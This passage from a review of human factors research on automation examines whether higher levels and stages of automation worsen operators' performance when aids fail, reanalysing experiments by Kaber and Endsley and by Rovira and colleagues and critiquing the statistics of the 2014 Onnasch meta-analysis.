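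The amount of practice can differ greatly between aids. In the air traffic experiment, the simpler aid highlighted up to 42 pairs of aircraft over the three sessions, 24 of them real conflicts and 18 near misses, and the students had to judge each pair. The other aid resolved the 24 conflicts itself, so its users had no highlighted pairs to judge and only needed to find the six conflicts it missed. A designer therefore can't tell from the 12.1-second delay whether to avoid automatic resolution or just give controllers more pairs to judge.

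Crocoll and Coury's design avoids this problem by replacing one kind of help with another, so a participant who sees a recommendation doesn't also see the status information. But that participant has less to check the recommendation against. If a wrong recommendation then does more harm, the cause may be the missing information rather than the aid's proposing an action. Showing the status along with the recommendation would supply that information, but it would increase the amount of automation again. An experimenter could run both versions, along with an aid that gives only the status. If the recommendation and status together caused more harm than the status alone, missing information could not explain the difference.

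The failure itself often changes with the stage, too, and some failures are easier to notice than others, however attentive the operator is. A wrong diagnosis can lead the pilot to choose the wrong recovery, whereas a wrong recommendation tells the pilot to use it. If an aid fails to highlight an aircraft, that aircraft looks like its neighbours. When an aid that resolves conflicts fails to act, the sign is a missing entry in the log of its actions.

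The space-capsule experiment kept this part constant by giving all three groups the same wrong diagnosis of the same fault, and stage made no visible difference. The groups were too small for this to be strong evidence against the critical boundary, but the design is a model for a fairer test, in which the aids fail in a function they all share and differ only in what they do next. Such a test would still miss the errors that only later-stage automation can make, such as a correct diagnosis followed by the wrong action. Designers need to know about those errors too, but they arise because the machine has another function that can fail, and they could affect operators who are just as attentive as before.

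## Laboratory experiments that change the level or only the display

Designers are often told to automate to a medium level, which is supposed to give much of the help of full automation while keeping the operator involved. This advice goes back largely to Endsley and Kiris (1995). *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* studied operators who kept different amounts of control over a navigation task automated with an expert system, a program that applies stored specialist knowledge. When the expert system failed, poor situation awareness went together with slow decisions. The loss of awareness depended strongly on how much control operators had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from actively working on the task to passively receiving the machine's output.

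This is a reason to keep operators active, but it doesn't favor a medium level of automation, since operators are most active when they do everything by hand. A medium level is the best choice only if it gives most of the routine benefit and avoids most of the loss under failure. To test this, experimenters have to measure routine performance and performance under failure at several levels.

### A scale that mixes levels with stages

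In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (1997), David Kaber and Mica Endsley use their own ten-level scale. They divide a control task into four functions: monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one, and implementing it. The level determines whether the person, the computer, or both perform each function.

| Level | Monitoring | Generating options | Selecting | Implementing |
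|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action support | Both | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Person | Computer |
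| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Generating and selecting both belong to decision and action selection, one of Parasuraman and colleagues' four stages. Monitoring belongs mainly to information acquisition, and information analysis has no column of its own.

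Only five of the nine steps up the scale change just one function. The step from level 1 to level 2 gives the computer a share of both monitoring and implementing. The other three steps each give the computer more of one function and less of another. From level 3 to level 4, for instance, the computer begins to help generate options, but the person takes back part of the implementation. A study that compares "levels" on this scale may therefore be comparing stages.

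If shared work counts as lying between the person's work and the computer's, then in 42 of the 45 pairs of levels, one level is at least as automated as the other in every function. The scale is therefore a reasonable ranking by degree of automation. To isolate the effect of level within one function, we have to compare levels that differ in nothing else. Levels 5, 6 and 8 differ only in who selects an option, levels 3, 5 and 7 only in who generates the options, and levels 2 and 3 only in whether the person still takes part in implementing.

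### Thirty students and ten levels

In the experiment, thirty university students eliminated coloured boxes of various sizes that moved across a screen at different speeds towards a deadline at the centre. They received a reward for each box they eliminated completely and a penalty for each one that reached the deadline. They could not eliminate every box on the screen, so they needed a strategy.

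Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two, the failure trials, the computer handed the whole task to the student three times, at random moments, for one minute each time. In the other two, the researchers froze the simulation three times and asked the student questions about its state. The 60 failure trials were spread over ten levels, an average of six per level, so the experiment could easily have missed modest differences between neighbouring levels.

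#### Normal operation

Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, concluded that operators benefit most from automated implementation, as long as the automation works. Students dealt with considerably more boxes at levels 2 and 3 than by hand, and more than at levels where the computer also helped with strategy.

Routine performance was worse when the student and the computer generated options jointly than when either did so alone. Joint generation is the medium level of automation for this function, so performance didn't rise steadily with the degree of automation. Kaber and Endsley suspected that students who had to produce options alongside the computer had too much to do. Calhoun, Draper and Ruff also found worse routine performance with more automation, in a 2009 experiment on routing unmanned aircraft. A higher degree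 of automation therefore doesn't guarantee even the expected gain in routine performance.

The number of boxes students dealt with did not differ significantly whether they selected the option (level 5), they and the computer selected it together (level 6) or the computer selected it (level 8). Levels 7 and 9, which also differ only in who selects, did not differ significantly either.

The ranking changes if we count the boxes that reached the deadline. Students missed the most by hand and the fewest at levels 7 and 8. A designer would therefore choose level 2 or 3 to increase output, but level 7 or 8 to reduce missed boxes. Kaber and Endsley described the gain in output as a benefit of "low-intermediate" levels and the drop in missed boxes as a benefit of "upper-intermediate" ones, and took both as support for intermediate automation. That category is so broad that almost any result would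 support it unless manual work or full automation performed best.

#### Taking over by hand

Students did better after a takeover if they had been taking part in implementation. They recovered control more slowly, and dealt with fewer boxes by hand, after levels 3 and 8. Kaber and Endsley said both levels required students to queue boxes in advance, and thought that planning ahead had distracted students from what was happening at the time.

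Kaber and Endsley single out levels 3 and 8 as the levels after which students recovered worst. Students had least to do at levels 9 and 10, which suggests that the degree of automation did not determine the loss. Level 3 is near the bottom of the scale and was one of the two best levels for output in normal operation, so it shows the trade-off between routine and failure performance at a low degree of automation. Level 2 divides the work in the same way, except that the student still shares the implementation, and it gave a similar routine benefit without the queue.

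The answers during the freezes are harder to fit into the theory. Students understood the priorities and progress of their tasks better at levels 6, 8, 9 and 10, where they no longer had to select options alone, than at the other levels, including manual control. Perception and projection did not differ reliably between levels. In such a busy task, students who had less to decide may have had more time to look at the screen. At level 8 they understood the situation relatively well but still recovered badly, so poor situation awareness, at least as these questions measured it, can't explain the poor recovery.

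#### The boundary at action selection

The critical boundary gives no reason to expect a large loss at levels 2 and 3, where the student still generates and selects every option. These levels automate implementation without automating decisions, which is possible because this scale lets functions vary separately. Yet recovery was poor at level 3. Since the computer did not make the choice at that level, the harm in this experiment came from removing the operator from implementation or from the queue that replaced manual implementation. Manzey and colleagues likewise found that operators had trouble returning to manual control only with the aid that carried out the repairs.

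These results concern only return-to-manual performance. The computer handed over a task, and students never had to notice a bad recommendation or decide whether to follow it. They also controlled the boxes by hand for three of the ten minutes in each failure trial, so they had regular practice and good reason to expect another takeover. The boundary could still matter when the automation gives wrong advice or fails unexpectedly.

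### Switching levels during the task

Adaptive automation shifts work between person and computer over time. In *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, Kaber and Endsley (2004) combined adaptive automation with low, intermediate and high levels of automation. Participants did a control task while also doing a second, monitoring task. The automation was on for 20, 40 or 60% of the time, and participants worked manually for the rest. The study also included fully manual and fully automated conditions.

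Low-level automation gave the best performance on the main task. Intermediate levels gave better situation awareness but did not improve performance or reduce workload. The share of time under automation affected the second task more, and participants monitored better when the computer ran the main task for longer. The effects of level and time under automation were not additive, because low-level automation did not give the best performance when the automated periods were longest.

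Kaber and Endsley considered the results generally supportive of intermediate levels, which is true if the goal is situation awareness. If awareness matters because it improves performance, the experiment gives little reason to prefer intermediate levels, since the group with better awareness did not perform better. However, the switches to manual work were scheduled, so they were not the kind of failure that the lumberjack effect concerns. An operator's extra knowledge might help only when something goes wrong without warning.

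### Wrong advice at several levels

In an experiment on military command decisions, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) compared an information aid with several levels of decision aid, and made the aids give wrong advice. Few other experiments make this comparison. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes the experiment in detail. Participants saw a battlefield map showing enemy units, friendly battalions, artillery and a headquarters. They had to identify the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly unit to engage it. A separate window showed the output of one of four aids.

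| Aid | What it showed | Accuracy when the aid was right | Accuracy when the aid was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Possible pairings of enemy and friendly units, with facts such as the distance between them | Smallest gain | No comparable drop |
| Decision, low level | All possible pairings in order of priority | Larger gain | Sharp drop |
| Decision, medium level | The three best pairings | Larger still | Sharp drop |
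| Decision, high level | The single best pairing | Largest gain | Sharp drop |

The aids were right either 80% or 60% of the time. When the decision aids were right, they also made participants considerably faster, which matters in a task meant to shorten the time between detecting a target and attacking it.

#### The effect of level

At the decision stage, a higher level of automation improved accuracy when the aid was right, but all three levels seriously harmed performance when it was wrong. The account by Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo doesn't suggest that the highest level did more harm than the lowest, although a difference might be hard to detect when all the losses are large.

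Taken at face value, these results favour the highest of the three levels, because it brings the largest gain and apparently no larger a loss than the others. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo nevertheless recommend a moderate level of decision automation for high-risk work, to leave room for the operator's judgement. There may be good reasons for that recommendation, but this experiment doesn't support it, because participants who saw three options or a full list also made mistakes. If the aim is to avoid the loss from wrong advice, the results favour leaving out the decision aid altogether.

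They also count against the prediction that a real choice between options protects operators. Participants with the full prioritised list could still see every option, but the computer had ranked the options, so the list may have worked much like a single recommendation. An unranked list of three options would have tested the prediction better.

#### The effect of stage

Performance under failure drops sharply between the information aid and the lowest decision aid, as it would if there were a jump at the critical boundary. This is better evidence for the boundary than most comparisons of stages provide, because the two aids are so similar. Both list pairings of enemy and friendly units, and the decision aid mainly adds an order of priority.

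Whether this is a change of stage depends on how we classify the information aid. On the ten-level scale derived from Sheridan and Verplank, a computer that lists all the possible actions is already at level 2 of decision automation. By that standard, all four aids support the decision, and the sharp drop occurs between two levels of the same stage. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, however, still count an aid as information automation if it suggests possible courses of action without assigning values to them. The drop is evidence for a boundary between stages only under their definition.

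Their explanation also concerns how options are evaluated more than the stage of automation. With the information aid, people can see the raw data and have to evaluate each option themselves. A decision aid evaluates the options for them and may hide the data, and its users may also stop looking for options it doesn't offer. This suggests that the critical step is from describing options to ranking them, wherever a taxonomy places that step.

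The type of error may also matter. A wrong ranking puts a bad option at the top, where people are likely to see it first, while an unranked list has no top position. The two aids can therefore fail equally often but differ greatly in how strongly they steer the operator toward a bad option. Showing the same raw data next to both lists would at least test whether hidden data caused the extra errors.

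The experiment included only one information aid, so it can't show whether raising the level of information automation is safe. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo propose that designers can take information automation to a very high level. They cite a 2000 study by Jones and colleagues in which highly automated help worked well when limited to analysing information and supporting inferences. An aid that hides everything it classes as irrelevant would be a harder test of this proposal, because the operator couldn't see what it had left out.

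#### The effect of reliability

Wrong advice caused a larger loss when the aid was right 80% of the time than when it was right 60% of the time. Complacency would have this effect.

A better aid can still be worth having. At 80% reliability there are four correct cases for every wrong one, so a decision aid beats an information aid if its extra loss in a wrong case is less than four times its extra gain in a correct one. At 60% reliability there are only one and a half correct cases for each wrong one, and the limit falls to one and a half times the extra gain. Higher reliability therefore raises the loss that a designer can accept, but it also raises the loss itself. Which effect is larger depends on the task. (The calculation treats every error as equally costly, which is doubtful in a battle.)

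The results of Rovira and colleagues and of Endsley and Kaber are compatible if the cause of the performance loss depends on the kind of failure. Recent practice in implementing actions seems to help when the computer stops and the operator has to do the work. If the computer instead gives wrong advice, the operator may accept its assessment of the options. A design that reduces one loss may therefore not reduce the other. For example, an operator who enters every command by hand but always follows the computer's first suggestion would keep the manual skill but still make the computer's mistakes.

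### The same aid with a different display

Experimenters can also test the theory by keeping the aid the same and changing only what the operator can see. If operators then perform better when the aid fails, a high degree of automation does not by itself determine how much performance is lost.

Wickens describes such a test from Fitri Trapsilawati's doctoral work in Singapore, which combined the results of two experiments. All 48 participants had experience of air traffic control. An aid recommended a manoeuvre for each conflict, and participants could overrule it. After several blocks of correct recommendations, the aid recommended a manoeuvre that would send an aircraft into the path of another one nearby. Wickens was mainly interested in this first failure.

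An ordinary radar display shows traffic from above, so controllers can't see vertical paths directly, even though many conflicts involve climbing or descending aircraft. Half of the participants had a second display that showed the aircraft from the side, with altitude on the vertical axis. If the aid recommended a climb, these participants could see whether another aircraft was in the way.

When the aid was right, participants performed much better with it than manually. At the first failure, participants without the side view resolved far fewer conflicts. The side view considerably reduced this loss and slightly improved performance when the aid was right, which is close to the "free lunch" Wickens hoped for.

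Participants also scored higher on situation awareness with the side view, but some of the questions were about a flight's relative altitude, which the new display showed directly. The higher scores therefore don't prove that a broader understanding of the traffic caused the better response. Participants may simply have seen the third aircraft when they looked at the recommended climb. Either explanation would be good news for a designer of this system, but it matters for the theory whether the display improved knowledge in general or made one type of error visible.

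Each group had 24 people, and each person can meet a first failure only once, so the size of the reduction is uncertain even if the direction is right. The radar without the side view was also a particularly poor display for checking vertical manoeuvres, so a controller who already has good altitude information might gain much less from the side view.

#### Whether the degree stays the same

It is unclear whether the side view raises the degree of automation. Both groups had the same decision aid, but the side view draws the vertical paths, which does some work that controllers would otherwise do in their heads. If that counts as automating information acquisition or analysis, the group with the side view had the higher degree of automation under level-by-level dominance. That group did better when the aid failed, contrary to the lumberjack effect. If the side view doesn't count as automation,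 two systems with the same degree produced very different losses when the aid failed. Either way, the degree of automation alone can't predict performance under failure.

The same problem affects many transparent designs. Eight of the 17 experiments in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* used displays based on a model with three levels of explanation: what the machine is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen. One interface for an autonomous member of an army squad showed the machine's resources and priorities, the predicted effect on its resources, and the uncertainty of these predictions. The predictions help the operator judge the machine, but they also come from automated analysis, and the operator may start to rely on them too.

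Across the 17 experiments, the reviewers found an overall trend towards a benefit from transparency. They considered its effect on situation awareness and performance promising, with no added workload, when people responded to a machine's proposals or supervised its work, but they did not extend this conclusion to people who only monitored. Results also varied with the task and with how well the designers had built the explanation into the main display. Two earlier reviews, each of five experiments, had found less consistent results, and more transparency did not always improve performance.

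The review is weaker evidence about failures than about transparency in general. Experiments qualified if they compared degrees of transparency and measured situation awareness, workload or performance, whether or not they included a failure. An explanation that helps people accept good advice faster could improve average performance without helping in the rare case when the advice is wrong. The reviewers also left out technical reports and other work without peer review, where null results may be more common.

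#### Tools for checking

A display that is always visible doesn't depend on the operator's decision to check, although the operator still has to look at it. Bowden, Long and Loft (2024) studied voluntary checking tools, which operators can use or ignore. In air traffic control, such a tool might show how close two selected aircraft will come if neither changes course. Checking then takes less effort, and the automation stays the same.

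The theory leads to conflicting predictions about such tools. If operators check too little because checking takes too much effort, a quick tool should help. But if they have become complacent because the automation has always been right, they may not use the tool either, in which case it would help least in systems that seldom fail.

People can use a checking tool and still make a bad decision. Most of the students who were misled in Manzey and colleagues' simulated space capsule had opened every reading they needed. A fair test of such a tool therefore needs to record whether people use it, what they learn from it, and whether they act on what they learn. Comparing its use under manual and automated control would also show whether automation itself makes people less willing to check.

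These studies suggest that some of the loss attributed to a high degree of automation comes from displays that make checking hard, but they can't show how much. Trapsilawati's participants experienced failures of an aid that recommended manoeuvres, but not of one that only supported their understanding of the traffic. Wickens acknowledges that no one has yet done the full experiment, which would combine two degrees of automation with two displays.

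Suppose controllers using an ordinary display resolve 80% of first failures with a low-degree aid and 50% with a high-degree aid. If a better display raises these figures to 85% and 83%, nearly all of the gap came from what the controllers couldn't see. If it raises them to 95% and 65%, the display helps both groups equally and the 30-point gap remains. The higher degree of automation would then harm performance in some other way, such as through lost practice or too much trust in the computer's choice, and a clearer display would not substitute for giving some of the work back to the controllers.

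## The meta-analysis of 18 experiments

Individual experiments have produced conflicting results on whether a higher degree of automation worsens performance under failure, and many had too few participants to settle the question. A meta-analysis combines the results of several experiments into one estimate. The 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey is the main numerical evidence for the lumberjack effect and the source of the claim that there is a critical boundary.

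### From 18 experiments to one number

Onnasch and colleagues searched databases, journals and conference proceedings from 1990 onwards, and asked colleagues for unpublished technical reports. An experiment qualified if it compared at least two degrees of automation on at least one relevant measure. Wickens and colleagues later described a stricter rule, under which each experiment also had to measure either situation awareness or performance after an unexpected failure. At least four of the 18 experiments do not meet this rule, because the published results contain neither measure for them. These are the experiments by Crocoll and Coury, Sarter and Schroeder, Rovira and colleagues, and Wright and Kaber.

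Onnasch ranked the conditions of each experiment by degree of automation, and Wickens and Manzey checked the rankings. The researchers then sorted the outcomes into six groups. Four cover performance on the main task and on a second task, each measured while the automation worked and after it had broken down completely. The other two are workload ratings and situation awareness.

"Failure" in this analysis means that the aid stopped and the operator had to do its work by hand. Missed events and wrong advice appear only indirectly, through errors that the researchers counted as signs of poor situation awareness. The wrong-advice experiments by Crocoll and Coury, Sarter and Schroeder, and Rovira and colleagues contribute no data to the failure or awareness results.

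A conventional meta-analysis compares effect sizes, which express how large each difference was. Few of the original papers reported them, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions by statistical significance instead. Two conditions received different ranks if they differed significantly (p < 0.05) and the same rank if they did not. For example, if controllers perform about equally well with two aids and significantly better with a third, the aids' performance ranks are 1.5, 1.5 and 3.

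The next step was to compare the ranking by performance with the ranking by degree. Kendall's tau measures how far two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse order. It works on pairs of conditions:

tau = (*C* − *D*) / √((*N* − *T*₁) × (*N* − *T*₂)).

*N* is the number of pairs, *C* is the number in the same order in both rankings, and *D* is the number in opposite orders. *T*₁ and *T*₂ are the numbers of pairs tied in each ranking. In the example, the degrees 1, 2 and 3 form three pairs. The first and second aids tie on performance, and the third performs better than both, as expected from its higher degree. So *C* is 2, *D* is 0, and tau is 2/√(3 × 2) = 0.816. A tau of 0.816 or −0.816 appears four times in the published results.

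Finally, Onnasch and colleagues averaged the taus for each measure, weighting every experiment equally, and used a one-tailed t test to check whether the average differed from zero in the predicted direction.

### The results for all the experiments

A positive tau means that the measure rose with the degree of automation.

| Measure | Experiments | Positive, zero and negative taus | Mean tau | Published p |
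|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 12, 3, 1 | 0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | 2, 2, 5 | −0.34 | 0.031 |
| Second task, routine | 8 | 3, 5, 0 | 0.29 | 0.042 |
| Second task, return to manual | 3 | 0, 3, 0 | 0 | Not tested |
| Workload ratings | 12 | 2, 4, 6 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | 2, 4, 5 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

The routine benefit is the firmest result. Only the experiment by Calhoun and colleagues has a negative tau.

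The return-to-manual result is weaker. The nine taus are −1, −0.837, −0.816, −0.408, −0.333, 0, 0, 0.025 and 0.333. Onnasch and colleagues mention five experiments with a negative effect and three without evidence of one. They don't mention the ninth, by Lorenz and colleagues, in which operators did somewhat better after a higher degree of automation. A two-tailed test, which allows for an effect in either direction, would give a p-value of about 0.06 instead of 0.031. The one-tailed test is defensible because the researchers had predicted the direction, but the choice matters because only the one-tailed p-value is below the usual 0.05 threshold.

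Onnasch and colleagues also report that the correlation (tau) with degree of automation was higher for routine than for return-to-manual performance in eight of the nine experiments that measured both. Their table has both values for only eight experiments, and the routine correlation is higher in seven of them. A higher routine correlation shows that the gap between routine and failure performance tends to widen as the degree rises, but not necessarily that operators handle failures worse. In three of the seven experiments, the return-to-manual correlation was zero or positive, so the gap widened only because routine performance improved. In the other four, routine performance tended to improve and return-to-manual performance tended to get worse as the degree rose.

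The paper's text gives the mean tau for the second task during routine work as 0.03, but its table gives 0.291. The table is right, since its eight taus average 0.291. Five of the eight are zero, and Onnasch and colleagues advised caution about this result.

The p-value for workload also seems to be wrong. With 12 experiments and the published t value of −1.284, a one-tailed test gives about 0.11, twice the printed 0.056. Endsley and Kaber, and Wright and Kaber, even found that workload rose strongly with the degree of automation, probably because their automation itself added work.

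One more experiment could change the conclusion about situation awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning applied the same ranking method to their study of nuclear operators and obtained a tau of 1, which means that awareness improved with the degree of automation. Adding that value would move the mean from −0.29 to −0.19, with a one-tailed p of about 0.17. Its inclusion is disputable because Wickens and colleagues do not accept that the study measured awareness of the plant's current state.

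The theory also predicts that the experiments with the greatest loss of awareness will have the greatest loss of performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues thought it striking that the two experiments with the strongest trade-off, by Kaber and colleagues in 2000 and by Manzey and colleagues in 2012, also had strongly negative taus for awareness. In their table, however, the strongest trade-off is in a 2011 experiment by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, which had taus of 1 for routine performance, −1 for return-to-manual performance and 0 for situation awareness. The other experiments fit the theory better. Endsley and Kiris, for example, found large losses of both awareness and return-to-manual performance, and Metzger and Parasuraman found neither. The pattern is suggestive, but it comes from a handful of experiments, and one of them contradicts it.

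### The numerical evidence for the critical boundary

Onnasch and colleagues also looked at the six experiments in which the degree of automation crossed from information analysis to action selection. They reported a mean tau of 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for return-to-manual performance in these six, compared with 0.51 and −0.34 for all the experiments. The individual values, which include those from an experiment by Cummings and Mitchell on supervising several unmanned aircraft, appear to be weaker evidence for a boundary between these stages than the mean of −0.90 suggests.

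| Experiment | Routine performance | Return-to-manual performance |
|---|---|---|
| Crocoll and Coury (1990) | 0.707 | No value |
| Sarter and Schroeder (2001) | 1 | No value |
| Cummings and Mitchell (2007) | 0 | No value |
| Rovira and colleagues (2007) | 0.837 | No value |
| Reichenbach and colleagues (2011) | 1 | −1 |
| Manzey and colleagues (2012) | 0.913 | −0.816 |
| Mean | 0.743 | −0.908 |

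Only two of the six experiments supply the figure of −0.90. The same three researchers ran both, and two of them, Onnasch and Manzey, are also authors of the meta-analysis. This doesn't make the results wrong, but it means that no other laboratory had contributed to the failure side of the boundary result. (The mean for routine performance is 0.74 in the table, not 0.68. The difference hardly affects the argument.)

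Without the two experiments, the mean tau for return-to-manual performance shrinks by about half, from −0.34 to −0.17, and a one-tailed test gives a p of about 0.14. The other seven experiments are compatible with either a moderate loss at higher degrees of automation or no loss.

Performance after a breakdown falls steeply in the two experiments that cross the boundary (a mean of −0.91) and hardly at all in the rest (−0.17). A supporter of the boundary could say that the theory predicts this large contrast. But of the 36 possible pairs of the nine experiments, two have a mean of −0.908 or lower, so two experiments drawn at random would give a result at least this strong about 6% of the time.

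Onnasch and colleagues also found the boundary while looking for anything that might explain why some experiments had a stronger trade-off than others. They considered other features too, including the participants' training and expertise, the number of tasks and the display's design. The more features researchers examine, the more likely one is to stand out by chance. They had a theoretical reason to examine the boundary, since the distinction between assessing a situation and acting on it was already well established in human factors, but they still needed new data to test it.

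The result from the space-capsule experiment of Manzey and colleagues has a further problem. Only the students whose aid had carried out the repairs did worse after losing it, while the groups on either side of the boundary did about equally well. If we rank the three aids by degree and treat the first two groups as tied in performance, tau is −2/√6 = −0.816, the published value. The loss would then come from automating implementation, one step after the boundary.

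Other patterns could also produce −0.816, such as two tied pairs with the manual group included. The published table contains only the taus, so we can't be certain what the ranks were. Whatever they were, the experiment shows no sign of a loss at the boundary. The experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues is therefore the only one of the 18 that could show a loss there when an aid stops.

The six experiments do not include those by Kaber and Endsley, although these had levels at which the computer selects the action. They were probably left out because the lower levels on their scale automate implementation, not information analysis, so the comparison does not start from an aid that only analyses information. In Endsley and Kaber's 1999 experiment, the tau for return-to-manual performance was 0.025. Counting it as a third crossing would have changed the mean from −0.91 to −0.60.

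The robotic-arm experiment by Li, Wickens and colleagues found severe losses at the later stages, which might have strengthened the result. But the meta-analysis used an unpublished version, for which the table lists taus for routine performance, workload and situation awareness and none for return-to-manual performance.

The −0.90 applies to operators who must do by hand what an aid used to do. It excludes the wrong-advice experiments, which provide most of the independent evidence for the boundary. A designer worried about bad advice should therefore rely on those experiments rather than on the meta-analysis.

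### The other possible explanations

Onnasch and colleagues examined other features, but none seemed to change the trade-off. They could not test whether training on a first failure of the automation helps, because no experiment included it. Practice time varied, but participants usually practiced longer when the task was harder. Four experiments gave participants a single task and the others two or three, with no visible effect on the results.

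These findings are weak evidence that the features don't matter, because only nine experiments had return-to-manual results. For example, Onnasch and colleagues said that expertise made no difference, but only one of those nine experiments, by Metzger and Parasuraman, had participants who were not students. They were more careful about displays, finding no relation between display design and performance after a breakdown but declining to conclude that good displays don't help, because the analysis had too little statistical power. The side-view display that Trapsilawati tested suggests that they were right to be cautious, though the aid in that experiment gave wrong advice rather than stopping.

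### The information lost in ranking

Ranking by significance lets experiments contribute to the same average even when their measures have no common unit, such as repair time in seconds and percentage of correct decisions, because either measure can show that one aid was better than another. However, tau then no longer depends directly on how much better it was.

In an experiment with two conditions, any significant difference gives a tau of 1 or −1, so a delay of half a second counts as much as one of half a minute if both are significant. The means of 0.51 and −0.34 therefore don't measure the sizes of gain and loss that a designer needs to apply the expected-value rule.

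Tau also depends on how many conditions an experiment has. Suppose that the highest degree of automation leads to significantly worse performance than every other condition, and that the others tie. With *k* conditions, tau is then −√(2/*k*):

| Conditions in the experiment | Tau if only the highest degree is worse |
|---|---|
| 2 | −1.00 |
| 3 | −0.82 |
| 4 | −0.71 |
| 10 | −0.45 |

The highest degree of automation could cause the same harm in all four rows. Adding intermediate conditions weakens the correlation, even though it makes the experiment more informative.

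The meta-analysis counts non-significant differences as ties, so a small experiment often contributes a tau of 0 even when the effect is real. If many researchers looked for the delay that Griffiths and colleagues found (0.46 standard deviations) with two groups of 14, about one in five would detect it and record a tau of −1. Nearly all the others would record 0, so the mean would be about −0.2. With two groups of 102, about nine in ten would detect it, and the mean would be about −0.9. The effect is the same size in both cases, so the mean tau partly reflects how many participants the researchers recruited.

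Onnasch and colleagues acknowledged that such coarse coding may have made them underestimate the trends. It can also lead to overestimates, because a small but significant difference counts as a complete reversal of the order. Researchers may also have published significant results more readily than nonsignificant ones, which would exaggerate the effects, although the request for unpublished reports reduces this risk.

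The rule of tied ranks also gives no clear ranking for one common pattern of results. Suppose operators resolve 80% of failures after using one aid, 70% after a second and 60% after a third. The first and third aids may differ significantly while neither differs significantly from the second. The second aid should then tie with both, but the first and third can't tie with each other.

The manual conditions affect the routine result differently, because some of the overall benefit of a higher degree of automation is the benefit of having any automation. In the space-capsule experiment, the tau for routine performance is 0.913, or 5/√30, which is the value for four conditions with one tie, so the fourth condition must be the manual group. Of the five pairs that support the theory, three compare an aid with no aid, and only two compare a higher degree of automation with a lower one. Without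 the manual group, tau would be 0.816.

The t test treats the experiments as independent, but several came from the same researchers. Endsley or Kaber is an author of five of the 18, and some of those five share a task or a scale of levels. If a feature of their method influenced the results, it did so in more than one experiment, and the test overstates the amount of independent evidence.

### Stage, level and the "medium" degree

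The meta-analysis can't show whether a change of stage and a change of level have the same effect, because each tau covers all the degrees in one experiment. For example, the tau of 0.837 for Rovira and colleagues' four aids combines one change of stage with two changes of level.

Comparing experiments with each other doesn't separate the effects of stage and level either, because each experiment has its own ranking. Researchers would have to label each individual comparison as a change of stage, level or both, and then pool the effect sizes within each group. Onnasch and colleagues compared the boundary experiments with all the experiments, including the boundary ones, rather than with a group in which only the level changed.

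Tau also can't show where performance drops within an experiment. With three aids, tau is −0.816 whether operators do well after using the first and equally badly after the other two, or equally well after the first two and badly after the third. If the aids diagnose, recommend and act, the loss would be at the critical boundary in the first case and one stage later in the second.

Onnasch and colleagues used their results to criticise the advice that a medium degree of automation is best. They argued that each increase in degree seems to raise the risk of poor performance after a breakdown, so designers can't find a degree up to which automation brings only benefits. A negative correlation is not enough to establish this, because it can occur even when a medium degree is best. If return-to-manual performance is best at a medium degree, second best at a low degree and worst at a high degree,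 the outcome ranks from low to high degree are 2, 3 and 1, and tau is −1/3. One of the experiments by Lorenz and colleagues has this tau for return-to-manual performance, though that value could equally result from the medium degree being the worst.

A test of the advice would compare routine and failure performance in the medium condition with performance in the conditions on either side of it. It would also need a definition of "medium" that holds across experiments, because the middle of three aids that all support analysis has little in common with the middle of three aids that support analysis, choice and implementation respectively.

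The researchers recommended that operators keep some part in selecting and implementing actions if the return to manual work is a serious concern. They thought the remaining risk would then probably be fairly low. Unlike the usual advice about medium levels, this recommendation allows a designer to automate the gathering and analysis of information heavily. The return-to-manual results give the recommendation little direct support. The mean of −0.17 for the other seven experiments doesn't describe automation that stays below the boundary, because some of those experiments compared aids that were already beyond it. Lorenz and colleagues, for instance, compared an aid that recommended actions with one that also carried them out.

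### Later analyses of related questions

Later meta-analyses have examined parts of the theory, mostly in driving. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) compares two degrees of automation with manual driving. Adaptive cruise control adjusts the car's speed to the traffic ahead, and highly automated driving also steers. With either system, situation awareness deteriorated if drivers turned to other tasks. The review still treats the two as markedly different, because only the driver of a highly automated car can look away from the road.

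This supports the link between degree of automation and attention, and suggests why the link varies. A higher degree gives drivers more opportunity to do something else, but their awareness suffers only if they take it. The difference between the two systems depends more on whether the remaining work forces the driver to look at the road than on the critical boundary, since both systems already control the car.

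Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, meta-analyzed studies of partial automation because earlier results conflicted. Some studies had found about the same workload as in manual driving, a pattern that also underlies several of the zeros in the 2014 table. They asked how partial automation affects drivers, not which degree of automation leaves drivers best prepared for a failure.

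A much larger analysis, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), combines 265 effect sizes from 87 studies and finds a moderate positive association between situation awareness and task performance. This makes the theory's link between awareness and performance more plausible than the 11 taus of Onnasch and colleagues could. But the analysis covers awareness in general, so it doesn't show that automation reduces awareness or that reduced awareness causes poor responses to failures.

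None of these analyses updates the 2014 comparison. A new one could use effect sizes, since recent experiments such as the one by Griffiths and colleagues report them. It could also separate aids that stop working, aids that miss events and aids that give wrong advice. The most useful addition would be return-to-manual results from other laboratories for pairs of aids that differ only in whether they recommend an action. Even three or four such experiments would be more than the −0.90 figure is based on.

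## Professionals in realistic simulators

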